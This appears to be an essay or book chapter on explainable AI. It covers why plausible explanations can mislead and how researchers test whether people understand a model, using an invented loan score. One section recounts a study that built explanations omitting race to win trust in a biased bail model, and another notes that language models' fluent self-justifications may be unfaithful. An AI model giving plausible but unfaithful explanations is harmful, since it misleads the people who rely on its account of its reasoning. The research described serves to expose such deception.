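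The more telling comparison involves 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They saw cases such as a young person with a master's degree, whom the model predicted to have a high income. They agreed with the model 90.71% of the time when the explanation highlighted education, but 83.57% of the time when it highlighted age, presumably because being young is an odd reason for high pay. To react differently, they must have noticed which feature the explanation highlighted. The drop is small, and agreement is not a measure of understanding, but it looks as if people first took in the explanation and then agreed less often because it was implausible.

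### Familiar terms

Chen and colleagues' alien can predict the model surprisingly well even when the terms are unfamiliar, because it only needs to recognise the same string when it appears again. A person with a table of coded features can do the same if somebody else has already worked out which codes apply to each case.

Most non-expert stakeholders are not in this position. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that "v04" lowered their score by one point and that the total was 0. The applicant can see that they would have got the loan without v04, but they can't tell that v04 means debts over 10,000. So they can't check whether the lender's record is correct or decide what to pay off. For anyone who wants to contest a decision or get a different one next time, the weaker form seems right. They need familiar terms or definitions of unfamiliar ones.

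This claim, however, is about whether the terms are familiar rather than whether the explanation is plausible. "A missed payment: +1" uses familiar terms but is implausible. Caruana and colleagues' model contains the opposite case, a graph in which a high level of blood urea nitrogen raises the risk of death. A doctor would find it plausible because high levels can indicate kidney damage or heart failure, but most patients have never heard of the substance. A lender or hospital that replaced jargon with plain words would make its explanations easier to understand without making the model's behaviour less surprising.

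### What prior knowledge does for learning

The best evidence for a link between plausibility and understanding comes from psychology, and it supports the causal form. In *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, Pazzani (1990) showed 88 students photographs of an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloon was small or large, and yellow or purple. Some students predicted whether the balloon would inflate when the person blew into it. The others predicted whether the photograph was an "alpha", a label with no meaning. After each prediction, the students turned the page and saw the correct answer.

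Each student had to discover one of two rules. Under the first, the answer is yes if the person is an adult or is stretching the balloon. This fits what people know about balloons, since adults are stronger and stretching makes a balloon easier to inflate. Under the second, the answer is yes if the balloon is small and yellow, which nothing people know about balloons would suggest. Pazzani recorded the last trial on which each student made a mistake, and stopped after six correct answers in a row or 50 trials. The averages were as follows.

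| Rule | Predicting inflation | Predicting "alphas" |
|---|---|---|
| An adult, or a stretched balloon | 9.4 | 30.8 |
| A small yellow balloon | 29.1 | 18.0 |

The students in each row saw the same photographs and had to find the same rule. They learned the rule that fitted their knowledge in less than a third of the time when the task was about inflation rather than alphas. The small yellow balloon rule took them about 11 trials longer when the task was about inflation. That difference falls just short of the 11.8 trials needed for statistical significance in Pazzani's test, so the experiment is better evidence that prior knowledge helps when a rule fits it than that it hurts when a rule conflicts with it.

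It is also evidence against the strong form. Pazzani scored anyone who never found the rule as 50, so an average of 29.1 means that at least some students learned that small yellow balloons are the ones that inflate. *Results of Experiment*, a slide on the website of Pazzani's university, reports that people learned even stranger rules. They took 3.5 trials to learn that dipping a balloon in water leads to successful inflation, and 7.6 trials to learn that snapping one's fingers does.

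Pazzani built a computer model, POSTHOC, to explain the differences. It starts with the knowledge that strong people and elastic balloons make inflation easier, and uses this to choose its first guess. If the true rule fits this knowledge, the program has few alternatives to rule out. If the rule is about small yellow balloons, the program tends to start with a wrong guess, for example that adults can inflate balloons, and has to replace it when the examples contradict it. The program learned faster than the students, but the four tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty for both.

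A later paper, *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning* (Murphy and Allopenna, 1994), compared concepts with meaningless features, concepts with meaningful features from unrelated domains, and integrated concepts, and again found that relevant prior knowledge made learning faster. *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge* (Kaplan and Murphy, 2000) found that such knowledge helped even when only one feature of each example was related to it and the other five were not. The parts of an explanation that make sense might therefore still help people understand it when a few other parts are surprising.

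Pazzani's students, though, had to discover a rule from examples, and their knowledge helped by reducing the number of rules they had to consider. Most explanations of models, like the loan table, state the rule, so the reader doesn't have to search for it. The experiments apply more directly to a teacher who sees software flag one student after another, each with its own local explanation, and gradually works out what leads the model to flag a student. This teacher is learning from examples, and will probably learn faster if the model relies on behaviour that teachers themselves would notice.

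For a rule that the reader is told, the causal form is still likely but has less support. One way to test it would be to show some people the original loan score and others the swapped one, take the tables away, and ask everyone to predict the lender's decisions. If plausibility helps, people who saw the original should make fewer mistakes. But part of their advantage would come from what they already knew about lenders, since people who had seen neither table would probably predict many of the original score's decisions correctly and many of the swapped score's incorrectly. People who saw the swapped table could therefore be less accurate and still have learned more from it.

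## What makes an explanation plausible, and when does that mislead?

Two explanations can be equally accurate and equally easy to apply, and people may still find one much more convincing. Machine learning researchers often practise on the records of 8,124 mushrooms, some poisonous and some edible. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two rules that a program learned from these records under different settings. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour, and the second if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule picks out 2,160 mushrooms and the second 2,192, all of them poisonous. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rule looks more convincing.

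Machine learning researchers have usually assumed that people prefer short models. Fürnkranz and colleagues doubted this and ran five experiments on what makes a rule plausible, by which they meant acceptable to a reader.

### Short rules against long ones

They recruited 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through a crowdsourcing site, paid them seven cents a judgment, and collected 2,958 judgments. In 2,056 of these, people compared two rules on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with "no preference" in the middle. In the other 902, people rated how relevant a single feature or condition seemed.

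Each pair contained a short and a long rule that covered about the same number of cases. In the instructions, Fürnkranz and colleagues defined "plausible" as "seeming reasonable or probable" and told people they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. They chose topics that most people can follow but few can judge reliably, so that the answers would reflect how convincing the rules looked. One traffic rule, for instance, predicts a low risk of accidents in Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006.

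They measured the relation between length and preference with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of all pairs of judgments in which a greater difference in length goes with a stronger preference for the longer rule, minus the share in which it goes with a weaker one. A tau of 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.37 would mean that a greater difference in length went with a stronger preference in 68.5% of pairs and a weaker one in 31.5%.

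| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Whether a film has good ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

People preferred the longer rules for mushrooms and cities. The results for traffic and films were not statistically significant, and people did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains. The mushroom result is less secure than it looks, because the analysis treats the 250 judgments as independent even though they cover only ten pairs of rules.

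Length can't fully explain why people find a rule plausible. In the earlier study of city rules that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people gave high ratings to the single-condition rules "many events take place" and "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" as signs of a high quality of living.

### What the longer rules had going for them

Some participants may have misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only the people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases, when they can only make it cover fewer.

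In the second experiment, new participants first had to pass a quiz on this point. Some questions included a rule whose conditions could not all be true at once, and people had to prefer the other rule. The share who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer city rules disappeared (tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03), while the preference for longer mushroom rules fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading "and" therefore seems to account for some of the preference. But people who pass a harder quiz may be more careful in general, which could also have affected the results.

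Fürnkranz and colleagues also discuss the **conjunction fallacy**, which people commit when they judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of people chose the second. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

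P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

The extra detail makes the description resemble Linda more closely, and people mistake the resemblance for probability. Extra conditions could make a rule more convincing in a similar way. The comparison is loose, though, because preferring a longer rule is not necessarily an error. In the invented loan score, the rule "approve anyone without a missed payment" is sometimes wrong. Adding the condition "who earns at least 30,000" makes it always right, though it then covers fewer applicants.

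A second bias is the **neglect of sample size**. Rule-learning programs usually report a rule's confidence (the share of matching cases it predicts correctly) and its support (the number of cases behind it). In the third experiment, 40 people saw both figures for the film rules. One rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right about 518 of the 995 films it matched, or 52%. Another covered only English-language films released in 2010 and was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. If these films are a random sample, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the difference is too small to show that the second rule is more accurate.

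Across all the film rules, people who saw the figures for confidence and support preferred rules with higher confidence (tau 0.24) but paid no detectable attention to support (tau −0.08). Without the figures, neither measure had been related to preference. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, recommend replacing percentages with counts such as "80 out of 100", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts. This may not be enough, since participants in the film experiment saw counts alongside the percentages and still ignored how many films each rule was based on.

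The **recognition heuristic** is the habit of assuming that a familiar thing ranks higher than an unfamiliar one. For example, people in the West tend to think Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. A long rule might seem more plausible because it has more chances to include something familiar. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues used the links to each condition's Wikipedia article to estimate how well known the condition was, and found no statistically significant relation with plausibility. The question remains open because counting links is a crude substitute for asking people what they recognise.

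Relevance had a clearer effect. For cities, people found a rule more plausible when its conditions seemed more relevant (tau 0.29 for the average condition and 0.31 for the most relevant one). For mushrooms, a rule was more plausible when its most relevant condition seemed more relevant (0.27), but slightly less plausible when the average relevance was higher (−0.11). These figures come from small groups, with only 31 people for mushrooms. A single relevant-sounding condition may be enough to make a rule plausible. That would also help longer rules, since each extra condition is another chance to include one.

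### Readers who know the subject

Two older studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe suggest that people who know the subject are more willing to accept long explanations. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. They expected the students to know something about labour agreements and to be unfamiliar with contact lenses. The students considered the larger models more comprehensible for the labour data but favoured the smaller ones for the contact lens data. With only two datasets, some other difference between them could explain the reversal. The students also gave only their opinions and did not have to show that they understood the models.

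In 1993, Kononenko found that doctors rejected a decision tree's rules because the rules were too short. The doctors preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. A rule that reaches a diagnosis from two symptoms may be accurate, but it leaves out things a doctor would normally check.

Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. A designer who lengthens an explanation to please doctors may therefore make it harder to use.

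### How researchers score plausibility

The crowd experiments measured plausibility directly, by asking people. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a shortcut. They ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, such as the words that make a message hateful or the region of a scan that contains a tumour. They then calculate how closely the model's explanation matches those marks. One common score is the number of features that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

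overlap = |human ∩ machine| / |human ∪ machine|

In the invented loan refusal, a false explanation can score higher than the correct one. The correct attribution gives points to two features, the job (+1) and debts (−1). A loan officer asked to justify the refusal might well name income and debts. The two sets contain three features in total and share only debts, so the correct explanation scores 1/3. A false explanation that named income and debts would score 1.

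*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that each proposed a new explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's 12 criteria.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that overlap scores don't work for explanations written in sentences, because there is no single correct text to compare them with. Some researchers use rubrics instead. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) proposes one that lets an assessor mark down a justification for implausible evidence, but notes that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception.

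### The case against plausibility as a target

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg call on researchers to evaluate the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations separately. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because few explanations would meet an all-or-nothing standard.

A reader's approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work that tested explanation methods by replacing a model's parameters with random numbers. If a method produces the same explanation after the replacement, it can't be explaining anything the model learned. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot notice this, however sensible the explanation looks.

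Plausibility and faithfulness can still occur together. *LExT* (2025) scored language models on both for their explanations of medical answers. Llama and Gemma did comparatively well on both, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron did poorly. But a pattern across models is weak evidence that a particular convincing explanation is faithful.

Jin and colleagues go further and recommend that nobody use plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They agree that a reader can understand an implausible explanation, such as that a model recognised a bee by the flower it was sitting on. Their main argument is that an explanation is correct only if it describes what the model did. If a model predicts that a tumour is malignant, the prediction should be checked against the tumour, but a doctor's reasons are the wrong standard for the explanation because the model may have reached the same diagnosis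 in another way. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which people should not judge by whether it shows them the stars they expected.

They also argue that people treat a plausible explanation as a sign that the conclusion is right. Between people this is often reasonable, since someone with good reasons is more likely to be correct. But most explanation methods aren't designed to make explanations of correct predictions more plausible than explanations of mistakes. In an earlier study of medical images, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between the two.

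In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. Each doctor made an initial judgment, saw a model's grade and a heatmap of the regions that had influenced it, and then made a final decision. The doctors also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their own clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not.

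Jin and colleagues take this as indirect support for the view that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept a prediction. But some of the difference could arise because people find an explanation more plausible when they already agree with the prediction. A doctor who had already reached the same grade as the model had probably looked at the same part of the scan, and would rate the heatmap highly for that reason. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was to grade, but that doesn't rule this out.

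A short calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and a model with probability *a*. The person accepts the model's answer with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is equally good in both kinds of case. Together they are right with probability

a·r + [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w)]·h

Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. If the person accepts 90% of the model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and answers the rest unaided, the pair is right in 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.8 = 89.6% of cases, which is better than either alone. If more plausible explanations lead the person to accept 90% of the wrong answers too, the result falls to 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 80%, the same as either alone. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, if plausibility is unrelated to whether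 the model is right, the pair can't do better than its better member.

Jin and colleagues also compared 16 post-hoc methods on the brain scans. The methods with more plausible explanations on average also had a larger share of misleading ones, meaning plausible explanations of predictions that were probably wrong. This alone doesn't show that more plausible methods do more harm, because a method that makes every explanation more plausible will produce more plausible explanations of both mistakes and correct predictions. According to the paper's theorem, the harm depends on whether people can still tell the two apart. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

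Plausibility scores are also hard to give up in practice. Researchers can't observe a complex model's reasoning directly, so they have to estimate faithfulness with indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". Plausibility is much easier to measure, which explains why people keep using it even though it isn't a measure of faithfulness.

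### Empty explanations

An explanation can increase trust even if it contains almost no information. In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people waiting at a photocopier whether she could go first. When she wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed.

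Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

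| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, but people given an empty explanation were at least as likely to feel that they had understood the algorithm as people given a real one. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because the mere presence of an explanation might improve trust.

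Convincing explanations don't always change what people do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. After answering, the participants saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Forty of the participants also saw a bogus explanation for each prediction. Spillner and colleagues picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it for an explanation.

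In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in a questionnaire (−0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Perhaps people rarely switched because they had already committed to an answer. No one remarked that some explanations mentioned things the AI had no access to, such as the singer's delivery.

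Implausible explanations can mislead people too. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants a system that classified images and explained each result. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they could see its results. Replacing these explanations with more sensible-looking ones might correct the underestimate, but only by giving people a false idea of how the system worked.

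### Explanations that leave out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) set out to make people trust a model that they would reject if they knew how it worked. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of bail records and asked which ones such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

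Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. Its short list of rules set different conditions for African American defendants and ignored both features the students wanted. For example, it rated an African American man as risky if he did not pay rent. They also built three explanations, each a separate list of rules that imitated the model's outputs. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

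| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race and gender, and with the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features, but without race and gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Adding the two wanted features seems to have increased trust further, from 70% to 88%, although with groups this small that increase could be due to chance. Such an increase would fit the crowd experiments, in which one relevant-sounding condition could make a rule more plausible.

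The trick works because different features can carry the same information. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. A model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ is at least 0, and an explanation says it does so whenever *x*₁ is at least 0. The explanation matches every output but names the wrong feature. Real features rarely match perfectly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can still closely match the model's outputs if the forbidden features can be reconstructed from the permitted ones.

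So showing that an explanation usually agrees with a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is faithful. To expose the bail model, someone would have to change a defendant's race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changed. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students do something similar with a tool that could describe how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

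Language models can write fluent justifications of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the plausibility of these justifications may hide that they are unfaithful.

### Making the model itself plausible

All these deceptions change the explanation but not the model. A developer can also change the model so that a faithful explanation of it agrees better with what people know.

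One way is to impose a monotonicity constraint, which requires the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. A lender might require that higher debts never raise an applicant's score:

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only in having higher debts

The original loan score meets this constraint and similar ones for income, missed payments and time in the job. The version with swapped labels breaks the last two, because it rewards missed payments and penalises longer time in the job. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues found that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected such constraints. Pazzani and colleagues then modified a rule-learning program to respect them.

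A developer can also favour rules whose conditions are related in meaning. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that people readily accept a rule that predicts a high quality of living in cities that have been a European capital of culture and have many book publishers. They are more doubtful if the second condition is instead the number of airlines founded there. In a 2014 study, members of the same team modified a rule-learning program to prefer related conditions, and its accuracy hardly suffered. This is possible when several combinations of features divide the cases in nearly the same way. For instance, latitude and longitude separate France's overseas departments from the others about as well as population and area do.

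Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to rely on the same features as people may improve its predictions. But they object to choosing or adjusting the explanation method while the model stays the same. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to monotonicity constraints, which change what the model does.

Another honest option is to leave out some details. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit more from an explanation that fits their situation and draws on familiar reasoning than from full algorithmic detail. One participant in its research asked for "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations". The paper recommends giving up completeness but not fidelity, so a lender could tell the applicant about the debts without listing every rule. It also warns that a language model may invent details when writing the explanation, and that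 readers may infer more from an easy explanation than it contains.

Changing the model is also risky, because the beliefs behind a constraint can be wrong or incomplete. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk of death would have made the pneumonia model safer to use for admissions, but it would also have removed the clue that earlier treatment had distorted the records.

A plausible and faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee that a model is fair. A court could replace Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model with the most trusted of the three explanations. The rules would then describe exactly how the court's model worked, with no mention of race or gender, but about 98% of its predictions would be the same as before.

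## How can one test whether a person has understood?

A reader can find an explanation convincing without understanding it, so researchers need tests that don't depend on the reader's approval. Understanding has no agreed definition, so they first have to choose one. For the invented loan score, a reasonable definition is that someone who understands it can predict its decisions, say what change would alter a decision, state the rule, and recognise a question the explanation leaves open.

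### What a person who understands can do

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by abilities like these, because researchers can observe what people do but not what goes on in their heads. They reviewed how philosophy, psychology, education and AI research treat understanding, and sorted the abilities into six groups.

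| Ability | What it means for the loan score |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Seeing that "−1" beside "debts over 10,000" means one point off the total |
| Assessing | Noticing that a table that rewards missed payments is unreasonable |
| Predicting | Working out whether a given applicant will get the loan |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would turn a refusal into an approval |
| Explaining | Describing how the points led to a refusal |
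| Designing | Drawing up a points table that meets a lender's requirements |

Abilities further down the table tend to be harder, but people don't always acquire them in this order. Someone who knows nothing about lending could explain exactly how the points led to a refusal and still be unable to assess whether the refusal was reasonable.

Predicting and intervening are easy to confuse. Predicting means working out the output from the facts of a case, while intervening means working out which facts would produce a desired output. A loan officer who has watched hundreds of decisions may be good at guessing who will get a loan without knowing what a refused applicant should change.

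Researchers have tested most of these abilities. In a 2014 study that Speith and colleagues describe, Piltaver and colleagues gave people decision trees and asked them to check parts of a tree, work out its output, and find which values would have to change to alter that output. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tested designing.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts this approach and counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the abilities. This standard is very low. An applicant who can read the word "refused" meets it by recognising the output, but few people would say that the applicant understands the loan score. Reporting which abilities a person has shown is more informative.

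Education researchers have a broader list. Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe hold that people who truly understand a topic can explain it, interpret it, apply it, take a critical perspective on it, empathise with other people's values, and reflect on their own beliefs. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used these "six facets" to analyse what 30 people said about the Austrian employment model. Each participant saw a flowchart of how the model and a counsellor would classify a fictional job-seeker. They later explained to the interviewer how the model would handle another person, and why it ranked a similar job-seeker higher. (The lower-ranked one was a woman with care duties, and the other was a man without them.)

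No participant showed all six facets, though several combined up to four in a single answer. One disagreed with the model's score for an older job-seeker, arguing that industries such as catering were short of staff and would overlook his age. Schmude and colleagues count this answer as explaining, interpreting and taking perspective. But the answer is about the labour market, and someone could give it without knowing how the model calculates a score. Schmude and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always separate people's understanding of the model from their understanding of public employment.

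The facets therefore seem better suited to testing whether people can discuss a decision than whether they can predict one. A companion paper, *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), adds that the researchers deliberately left out counts, so the study has no scores for comparing explanations.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

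*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels by whether they involve people and how realistic the task is.

An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on real people doing real tasks. For example, a lender could send its explanation to refused applicants and count how many find an error in their records. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help people do the same task. This is the most direct test of whether an explanation is useful, but it is slow and expensive. People can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as when an applicant may get the loan on the second attempt because they have found a better job.

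A human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. The lender could show its points table to volunteers and ask them to work out the decisions for invented applicants. This costs less and lets the tester choose the cases, but success may not carry over to real use. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier researchers who concluded that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their ability to predict a model is a good guide to how much the explanation helps a person and an AI work together.

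In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers measure a property of the explanation, such as its number of conditions, as a substitute for how well people understand it, without testing any people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Pinto and Paquette think that stability may be the only quality that researchers can evaluate effectively in this way. Counting conditions, for example, would rate the original loan score table and the version with two labels swapped as equally easy to understand, because both have four conditions, even if people made more mistakes with one of them.

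### Six instruments for the loan score

Suppose an applicant earns 35,000, has missed a payment, has been in their job for three years and has no debts. A tester shows volunteers the original points table, with its threshold of 1, and asks them these questions.

| Instrument | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the lender approve the loan? | No, because 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 |
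| Counterfactual simulation | Which single change would reverse the decision? | No missed payment, which gives a total of 3 |
| Stating the rule | In your own words, when does the lender refuse a loan? | After any missed payment. Otherwise, only if income is below 30,000 and the applicant has either less than two years in the job or debts over 10,000 |
| Limits of the explanation | Which factor refuses most applicants? | The table doesn't contain enough information to tell |
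| Choice between explanations | Which of these two explanations is better? | None |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | How far do you agree that you understand this explanation of how the loan score works? | None |

### Predicting the decision

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". When the model is wrong, the correct answer is therefore the model's wrong output. The applicant in the example might well repay a loan, but a volunteer who answers "approve" for that reason has predicted what the applicant will do instead of what the model will output.

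The example is a useful test because it exposes the mistaken belief that a good income makes up for a missed payment. However, someone who has never seen the table might answer correctly just by assuming that lenders dislike missed payments.

The tester therefore has to choose the cases carefully. Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 kinds of applicant, and the lender approves five of them and refuses 11. A person can predict most of these decisions from a very incomplete idea of the table.

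| What the person believes | Kinds of applicant predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The lender refuses everyone | 11 of 16 |
| The lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and approves everyone else | 13 of 16 |
| The lender approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 and has no missed payment, and refuses everyone else | 15 of 16 |
| The full table | 16 of 16 |

Someone who looks only at income and missed payments has ignored half of the table. The only applicants who reveal this are those with a low income, a steady job, low debts and no missed payments, who get the loan with a total of 1. A test without such an applicant can't distinguish this person from someone who has understood everything.

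If people cannot look at the explanation while they answer, the test also measures their memory. With the table in front of them, they only need to add up points. The participants in Schmude and colleagues' 2023 study could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, and people throughout the sample had trouble because they forgot parts of it. Whether to let people see the explanation during the test depends on how they will use it in practice. A refused applicant can keep the letter, while a teacher in a busy classroom may have to rely on memory.

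*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) also lists a test in which people predict when a model will be wrong. It describes a game by Bansal and colleagues in which players earned money according to their score. Players found failures harder to predict as the data and the model became more complicated. For the loan score, the tester could ask which approved applicants will fail to repay. The points table alone isn't enough to answer this, so the question tests knowledge of lending as well as of the model.

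### Changing the decision

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an explanation, an input and an output, and says what would have to change to produce a different output. Four single changes are possible for the applicant with the missed payment. Without the missed payment, the total would be 3. With a lower income it would be −2, and with either a new job or large debts it would be −1. Only removing the missed payment would change the output, so a person who guesses has a 25% chance of being right.

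Other applicants have more than one way to reverse the decision. The applicant from earlier, with an income of 26,000 and debts of 12,000, could pay off some debt or earn 30,000. A multiple-choice question about this applicant should offer only one of these changes, or accept both as correct.

Another weakness of multiple choice here is that a person can try each option in turn, add up the points, and stop when the total reaches 1. This is forward simulation repeated up to four times, and it needs no reasoning back from the desired result. An open question ("What would have to be different?") tests backward reasoning better but is harder to score.

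In a variant of the test, the tester specifies the change and asks for the new output. For example, the tester might ask whether the decision would be different if the applicant also had debts of 15,000. It would not, because the total would fall to −1. The Court of Justice suggested that information about how such changes affect the output could be enough to explain a credit profile.

A correct answer shows that the person knows which facts mattered in this case, but they may be unable to change those facts. For example, they can't undo a missed payment.

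### Stating the rule

Two people can make the same predictions for different reasons, and a tester can sometimes learn those reasons by asking them to state the rule. Suppose a volunteer says, "They turn you down if you've ever missed a payment, and otherwise you're fine." This is partly right, and the tester can see which part is missing. An open answer can also reveal a false belief that no prediction question tested, such as that the lender looks at the applicant's age.

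The tester can score the volunteer's answer against a checklist of the rule's parts, or use it to predict the decision for each kind of applicant. The volunteer's version gives the right decision for 13 of the 16 kinds. It is probably fairer to use the checklist as well, because a version that omits half of the table can still get 15 right.

Open answers favour people who are good with words. Speith and colleagues point out that a person can know how to alter an output without being able to say how. One car mechanic in Schmude and colleagues' 2023 study said that he had halfway understood the employment model: "they simply take the data and... I don't know how to explain it." A few prediction questions would have helped to tell whether he hadn't understood the model or just couldn't find the words. Conversely, some people can repeat an explanation fluently but can't apply it to a new case.

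### Knowing what the explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that genuine understanding includes knowing what an explanation does not cover. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom several explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about information in the explanation, so it was either true or false. The other was about something the explanation left out.

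One explanation, for instance, was a bar chart showing how important each measurement was to the model overall. People could see from it whether glucose was the most important factor, but they could not infer that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. A bar's length shows only how much a measurement matters, not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

In the loan example, someone might say that missed payments cause the most refusals because they deduct three points. But the table doesn't show how many applicants have missed a payment. If only one in 50 has, and half of all applicants earn less than 30,000, low incomes could easily cause more refusals.

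Whether a person can answer a question depends on which explanation they saw. People who saw the points table can tell whether debts counted against the applicant with an income of 26,000. People who saw only the letter, which stated that an income of 30,000 would have been enough, should answer that they cannot tell.

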